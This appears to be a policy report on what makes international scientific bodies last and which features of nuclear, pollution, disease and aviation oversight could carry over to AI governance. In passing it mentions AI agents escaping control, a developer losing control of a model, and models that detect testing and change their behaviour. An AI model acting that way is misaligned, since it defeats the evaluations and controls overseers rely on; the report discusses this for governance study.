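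Pugwash has outlived its founders, including Rotblat, who died in 2005. In July 2025 it helped host a meeting in Chicago organised by about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* quotes a *Nature* article from that week, which reported that informal exchanges like those between American and Soviet scientists no longer happen "to the same extent". A year later Pugwash brought 20 specialists to Rome for a one-day workshop on AI and nuclear weapons. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* reports that they welcomed the chance to meet people from industry, since AI companies often know little about nuclear issues and governments know too little about how companies build AI. Pugwash can evidently still bring people together, but it is harder to tell whether governments still use it as a channel to their rivals.

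### GISAID and the credit for virus data

GISAID, a very large database of virus genomes, grew out of a dispute over bird flu. By early 2007, Indonesia had stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. GISAID opened in May 2008 with rules that protected contributors, and Indonesia was one of the first countries to share data through it, according to EncycloReader.

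GISAID's users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and not pass the data on. A scientist in a poorer country can therefore release a genome quickly with less fear that a richer laboratory will publish the discovery without credit. In March 2021, GISAID held more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries, according to *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021). By November 2026 it counted 22,655,610 submissions, though that total also includes other viruses, such as flu and mpox.

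Somebody has to enforce these rules, and GISAID's disputes have mostly been about who enforces them and how. In April 2023, the journal *Science* reported that GISAID had cut off researchers who criticised it. GISAID denied this but promised to improve its governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

The next dispute affected how well scientists could track new variants. Since early 2020, GISAID had supplied a regularly updated file of coronavirus data to Nextstrain, a free website that shows how viruses are evolving. GISAID stopped supplying the file on 1 October 2025. Bedford and Neher, who help to run Nextstrain, report in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) that GISAID cited limited resources and complained that too few people downloaded a data package that came with the arrangement.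 They reply that the package was a by-product and that many people still visited the website. GISAID offered to run the analysis itself, but they wanted to keep control of their methods.

GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends four such decisions without naming anyone. If its account is right, GISAID had good grounds in at least one case, because a dashboard had let anonymous visitors download details of more than 17 million viruses. In the case that matches Nextstrain's, GISAID alleged no leak and again cited low use. GISAID says all four people kept ordinary access to the database.

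GISAID has lasted in the sense that laboratories still send it data, but its protections for contributors do not protect the people who build public tools with those data. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* argues that governments cannot base a global system on an organisation that can decide alone to restrict access, and that WHO should run its own database. Among the alternatives to GISAID, an older network of American, European and Japanese databases allows anonymous downloads, which many contributors dislike, and Pathoplexus, a newer database run by scientists, is still growing slowly. In November 2026, governments were still negotiating how to share virus data under WHO's pandemic agreement.

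### ProMED's unpaid moderators

ProMED shows that a useful service can still run out of money. It began in 1994 as a free email list about disease outbreaks. Part-time expert moderators check reports from doctors, officials and newspapers, add comments and send them to subscribers worldwide. In February 2003 they circulated an early report from southern China of the disease later named SARS. On 30 December 2019 they passed on news of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan.

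The International Society for Infectious Diseases, a non-profit organisation, runs ProMED. In July 2023 the society announced that it was short of money and would start charging for subscriptions. It complained that others were copying ProMED's free reports and reselling the information. The following month, 21 moderators announced in an open letter that they were suspending their work, partly because the society was late in paying them.

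ProMED was still publishing in 2025. That year Boston University launched a free service called BEACON with help from former ProMED staff, so some of ProMED's expertise is now at a competitor. Every health ministry benefits from an early warning whether or not it has paid for one, so each has a reason to let others pay.

### Which conditions hold up?

The four bodies differ in six respects that might explain how well they have lasted.

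| Condition | COSPAR | Pugwash | GISAID | ProMED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine technical product | Mission rules | None | Virus genomes | Outbreak alerts |
| Benefit to each contributor | Protects its own research | Private contact with rivals | Credit for data | Goes mostly to readers |
| Stable money and staff | Agencies bear most costs | Depends on donors and hosts | Support from several governments | Failed in 2023 |
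| Protected but limited link to governments | Agencies hold half the seats | Informal | Partner governments, disputed oversight | Weak |
| Agreed data rules | Common tests | Confidential discussion | Strict, with disputed enforcement | Free copying, then a plan to charge |
| Replaceable leaders | Fixed terms | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The evidence that a routine technical product helps an effort last is fairly strong. Besides those of COSPAR and GISAID, examples include the seismic bulletins of the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) and EMEP's tables of which countries sent sulphur to which others. Officials who need a figure or a rule for their daily work have a reason to keep the people who supply it. Such a product is not essential, since Pugwash lasted without one, and ProMED nearly failed despite having one.

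Several cases also support the second condition, that each contributor gets something back. A laboratory that gives GISAID a genome gets credit, and a country that sent EMEP its measurements learned where its pollution came from. By contrast, ProMED mainly benefited readers who contributed nothing.

Scientist-led efforts need stable funding, and its source can affect how long they last. EMEP became more secure when a treaty required many governments to pay a yearly share. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations* describes regional centres that help countries use satellite data. Local partners in these centres can find regional or national funding after foreign donors leave.

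A simple calculation shows the value of having several funders. If a funder has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance that it stays for ten years is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

With three such funders, any one of which could keep the work going, the chance that at least one stays is

1 − (1 − 0.35)^3 ≈ 73%

In practice the gain is smaller, because the same recession or political quarrel can drive all three away.

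How close a body should be to governments depends on its subject. COSPAR and the GSE gave officials a role while scientists did the technical work. Andresen and colleagues find that scientists need autonomy while they produce their findings, and that governments need some involvement before they will act on them, especially where the politics are bitter. The ozone panels could be more independent because their subject was less divisive. Several cases support combining scientific autonomy with government involvement, but they do not point to one correct distance.

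The evidence on data rules is more mixed. Common methods helped COSPAR, the GSE and EMEP, but two other claims rest mainly on GISAID: that scientists will share data they would otherwise withhold if their credit is protected, and that rules are not enough if users do not trust whoever enforces them.

Of the factors in this section, having replaceable leaders has the weakest evidence behind it. COSPAR limits its leaders' terms and Pugwash outlived its founders, but the GSE did well with only two chairmen in twenty years. Critics have raised questions about GISAID's creator, Peter Bogner, but this is a single case, and GISAID disputes much of the criticism. Having someone who could take over probably matters more than changing leaders often.

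All of this evidence is skewed towards surviving bodies, because they keep websites and archives and have staff who answer questions. If eight out of ten surviving bodies had a routine technical product, but so did eight out of ten defunct ones, the product would not explain why the survivors lasted. Hardly anyone has counted the defunct ones. One of them, Outbreak.info, was a website that tracked coronavirus variants. It had a useful product, as ProMED did, but its support ended in January 2025, according to Bedford and Neher.

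### How would the AI bodies fare?

In 2024 Chatham House called for protecting the independence and resources of scientists' exchanges on AI. The main AI efforts depend on quite different funders and hosts.

| Effort | Who pays | Who hosts | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Mainly philanthropists | The Safe AI Forum and local partners | Donors leave, or Beijing or Washington discourages scientists from attending |
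| *International AI Safety Report* | Largely Britain | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila | A change of priorities in London |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | The United Nations | Donors leave, or governments cannot agree on new members when terms end in 2029 |
| International testing network | Member governments | National AI safety institutes | Important members lose interest |

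The testing network comes closest to having a routine technical product, because its members can reuse its methods when they test their own countries' models. However, the United States has missed two of the network's three exercises. IDAIS is more like Pugwash, because its main results are statements and personal contacts. It kept meeting while the United States tightened its chip controls, but its known funding comes from only a few donors.

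Researchers start with an advantage in trust. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed experts on AI governance. The experts rated research communities among the most trustworthy groups in the field and companies the lowest, but thought researchers lacked the power to shape decisions.

None of the four efforts has yet had to replace its founding leaders, since even the oldest, IDAIS, only began in 2023. Yoshua Bengio helps lead all but the testing network, so his retirement would affect three of them at once.

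## Which features carry over from other technologies to AI?

COSPAR's planetary protection rules have lasted for sixty years, but a copy of the committee would not necessarily work for AI. Few organisations can send anything to Mars, and those that can don't want to ruin their own search for life there. AI developers are in a different position. A more careful way to learn from such cases is this:

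1. Identify what the effort achieved.
2. Name the feature it depended on, ideally by comparing it with an effort that lacked that feature.
3. Ask whether frontier AI has the feature.
4. If it doesn't, look for something else that could do the same job.

The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) gave rival governments seismic readings that each could check. This depended on the fact that seismic waves from a nuclear test reach other countries whether or not the testing country agrees. Biologists had no similar signal to monitor, so no instrument could have warned anyone about He Jiankui's gene-edited embryos. AI training doesn't produce such a signal either, so a monitoring network for AI would need another source of evidence.

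| Feature | Nuclear testing | Air pollution | Hazardous biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable from afar? | Yes, except perhaps very small or muffled tests | Yes, once it arrives | Hardly | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
| Number of actors | Eight countries known to have tested | Dozens of countries, many thousands of sources | Thousands of laboratories | Few leading developers, very many users of open-weight models |
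| Who holds the data? | Anyone with seismometers, though true yields are secret | Governments and shared stations | The laboratory | Mostly the developer |
| Private ownership | Little | Mixed | Mixed | Nearly all |
| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Years | Months |
| Can anyone undo a release? | No, but the test itself does not spread | Emissions can stop, nature recovers slowly | Often not, if a germ spreads | Yes for hosted models, no for open-weight ones |
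| Is safety knowledge hazardous? | Sometimes | Hardly ever | Often | Sometimes |

### What can outsiders see?

Satellites can show a large data centre but not what its chips are doing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how nuclear inspectors can get more revealing evidence. Enriching uranium for weapons scatters distinctive particles that they can detect some distance away, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

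Governments can at least avoid making outside observation harder. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It identifies ten clauses in which countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar instruments, and seven that banned concealment. All 17 were in treaties between two countries. The United States and China could make the same promises about large data centres without giving up much, since satellites already photograph them.

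### How many parties have to agree?

The number of actors depends on the risk. Few companies can train the most capable models, but anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight one. Use can also shift quickly. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September.

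More parties also make inspection harder to organise. If each of n countries inspects all the others, they need n × (n − 1) arrangements, which is two for two countries and 380 for 20. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that countries inspected each other directly 95% of the time under two-party treaties, while treaties with more members used an international organisation's inspectors 47% of the time. Washington and Beijing could therefore start by inspecting each other, but a wider agreement would probably need a common inspectorate.

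### Companies have most of the evidence

Governments that tested nuclear weapons had their own records to offer in negotiations, while governments negotiating about AI would first have to get the evidence from companies. Much air pollution also came from private plants, but officials could estimate a plant's sulphur emissions from the fuel it burned. Officials cannot work out how an AI model behaves from the number of chips used to train it.

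Private ownership does not rule out inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, inspects many private energy companies. Baker writes that countries without nuclear weapons feared inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. American AI companies might likewise find inspection more acceptable if their Chinese competitors had to undergo it too.

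Inspectors would also need to understand what they were inspecting, and companies can outbid any inspectorate for people with that expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Does carelessness hurt the careless?

Some of the sulphur a country emitted fell on its own territory, which gave its government a selfish reason to act, though not always a sufficient one. Governments also had little reason to fear that cleaning up their power stations would help a rival gain military power, whereas a government that slows its AI developers may fear this.

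Some AI risks resemble pollution in that they can also harm the country they come from. A criminal can use an open-weight model against hospitals in the country where it was trained, and an escaped AI agent may attack its developer's customers. Rivals therefore have more reason to work together on misuse and accidents than on limiting their models' capabilities.

### Twenty years or a few months?

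The GSE had twenty years to prepare, and the physics of seismic waves stayed the same throughout. Chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas AI capabilities change substantially within 6 to 24 months.

Thresholds based on training computation are particularly perishable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals whose lowest thresholds for regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. One set of researchers wanted annual revisions, and another thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a model that now takes 10^25 operations would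 need only

10^25 / 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^22

About 15 chips, each doing 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, could complete roughly 4 × 10^22 operations in 90 days. Inspectors could not find them by satellite.

### Mistakes that spread

AI resembles either a nuclear test or a germ that escapes from a laboratory, depending on how a developer releases it. Nobody can copy a bomb from the energy and any fallout that a test releases, but an escaped germ can multiply. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear technology, points out that copies of an open-weight model spread cheaply.

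*Beyond Training* rates 15 of 20 methods for governing deployed models as ready now, including filters on a model's answers and limits on what an agent may do. But several of these fail if a skilled person retrains the model. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to do most of their checking before release, much as a biologist has to choose the right laboratory before starting an experiment.

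Publishing safety research is riskier in some fields. A table of sulphur deposits could not help anyone produce more sulphur, but the H5N1 papers described both a danger and how to create it. AI falls between the two, because Bucknall and colleagues judged agreed procedures safer to share than tests of what models can do.

### What is the nuclear comparison good for?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and use old proposals to show that ambitious ideas once received serious attention.

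In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some researchers conclude that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. A freeze on data centres at their present size, for instance, would leave China far behind.

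Hatz included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so the sample probably overrepresents people who find the comparison helpful. The review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether their advice would work. There has also been only one nuclear age, so researchers can't observe what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

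Many critics object to the best-known proposal, an "IAEA for AI". Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argued that the technologies are too different for the nuclear model to work well. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons:

- AI has far more everyday uses than nuclear technology.
- No ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Smugglers move chips across borders, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.
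- Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI grows gradually with performance.

These are good arguments against rationing AI like uranium. The second has become stronger since Kaplan disclosed how little computation most recent Claude models needed. The third helps explain why scientists find it hard to say exactly where a red line lies. But none of them is a reason to avoid borrowing the GSE's methods, because the group only compared measurements and did not restrict anything.

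### Baker's lessons from nuclear inspections

Baker studied how countries verified compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, American–Soviet limits on missiles and warheads, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq, for example, came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s, doing some of the work in buildings next to sites the IAEA was inspecting. The inspectors were there to check the facilities Iraq had declared, and they had little authority to look for secret ones.

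The IAEA's inspections focused on declared facilities partly because negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would report any secret ones and that most countries would find them too difficult to build. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, dozens of countries accepted broader inspections. Negotiators who limit an AI agreement to large, declared data centres would also be assuming that nobody can do anything dangerous in a small, hidden one.

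To prepare for AI, Baker recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors used a simple version of this when they counted warheads under soft covers that hid the design. Baker also recommends that governments set up a limited inspection system early and make it easy to expand. The IAEA's first inspection system covered only research and experimental reactors, grew to include all declared nuclear facilities, and then gained powers to look for undeclared ones. Changes that the agency's members could adopt by majority vote came years sooner than those that national parliaments had to ratify.

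With such preparations, Baker thinks, the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. The nuclear record is a weaker foundation than it looks, however, because few countries tried to cheat the strongest systems. If a system catches only half of all serious violations, the chance that it catches three out of three is still

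0.5^3 = 12.5%

Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, which has a stake in what inspectors are allowed to see. The argument also applies only to training that needs thousands of specialised chips. The argument is least helpful for open-weight models, which people can misuse long after training ends.

### Treating AI incidents like outbreaks

Yang thinks the Washington–Moscow hotline is the wrong model for most AI risk. A few states keep nuclear weapons in known places under a chain of command, whereas AI models spread among companies and users everywhere. Public health officials are used to dangers that spread this way.

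Under the World Health Organization's regulations, a government must report even a single case of smallpox or of certain new types of flu, before anyone knows how far it will spread. AI laws mostly lack such a rule. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a similar one for AI, which calls for immediate international action if a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, someone steals a model's parameters, or a developer loses control of a model. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have met the last condition, without proof of injury.

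Gomez and colleagues then applied their full set of criteria to ten cases. Five warranted international coordination, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, warranted neither. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part.

Slow, widespread harm was harder to handle. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no starting date and always crosses borders, so an alarm would sound either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest sounding it when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

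Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many people use the product. If reports of harm from a chatbot double while its number of users triples, reports per user fall by a third. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends estimating trends in harm and use separately.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested this approach on self-driving cars, because California makes companies that test them report collisions and publishes the miles driven. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, they found only 75 incidents involving self-driving cars over 128 months, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. They concluded that statistical models of such data could not determine the risk by themselves, and recommend that experts use the models to judge whether a type of harm is,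 for example, rare, growing or under control. Chatbots have no public equivalent of California's mileage records, so experts would have less data for judging harms from chatbots.

AI also differs from disease in who can study it. Doctors can take samples from patients, and laboratories in several countries can study the same virus, but the developer of a closed AI model decides who may examine it. Unlike viruses, some AI models also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

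### Learning from near misses, as airlines do

Aviation is a better model for learning from accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, requires countries to investigate serious near misses as well as crashes, with the aim of preventing future accidents rather than assigning blame. UK AISI's account of its own mistakes in July took a similar approach. A company that expects a fine has less reason to be so frank, which is an argument for keeping safety investigations separate from punishment.

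Aircraft makers must document their software thoroughly and let outsiders check it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that these principles suit AI even if the technical standards do not. Aviation engineers certify a design whose intended behaviour they have specified in detail, which AI researchers cannot yet do. Scholefield and colleagues quote UK AISI's statement that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

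Aviation safety depends on accident investigations and on a treaty that nearly every country has joined. Until AI has a similar treaty, developers and institutes can copy the investigations, but nobody can make a foreign company take part.

### Which features transfer?

Common methods, trial exercises, shared vocabulary and narrow first tasks carry over well to AI because they depend on how people work together rather than on what they measure. The joint tests of AI agents have already shown the need for common methods.

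Trials can reveal faults before a real emergency. Gomez and colleagues found gaps in their criteria just by working through ten cases on paper. American and Chinese officials could test their new alert channel the same way, using the July attack, without revealing secrets.

AI companies still lack a shared vocabulary. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", so nobody can add the two figures or say which company's users are worse off.

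Starting with narrow tasks has good historical support. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with limited, practical steps. Examples include the IAEA's early inspections and the first international sanitary convention (1892), which dealt only with cholera. GCSP's similar claim about aviation is less convincing, because governments agreed on broad rules for flying as early as 1919. The cholera convention was also a treaty, so narrow first steps are sometimes taken by treaty.

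Other features need a substitute:

- **Signals from abroad.** Satellite images can replace part of what seismic waves provided, but outsiders also need access to developers' records.
- **Governments' own data.** Contracts like METR's with Anthropic can open some company records until a law requires it.
- **Time.** Scientists can keep a stable testing procedure and revise its questions and thresholds on fixed dates.
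- **A government willing to accuse another.** Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that countries tend not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger one automatically.

A few features do not carry over at all. Negotiators cannot expect a computing threshold to stay useful for decades, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did. Governments cannot control any AI ingredient as tightly as plutonium. The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop harm at the source, as a polluting factory can, because the developer no longer controls the copies.
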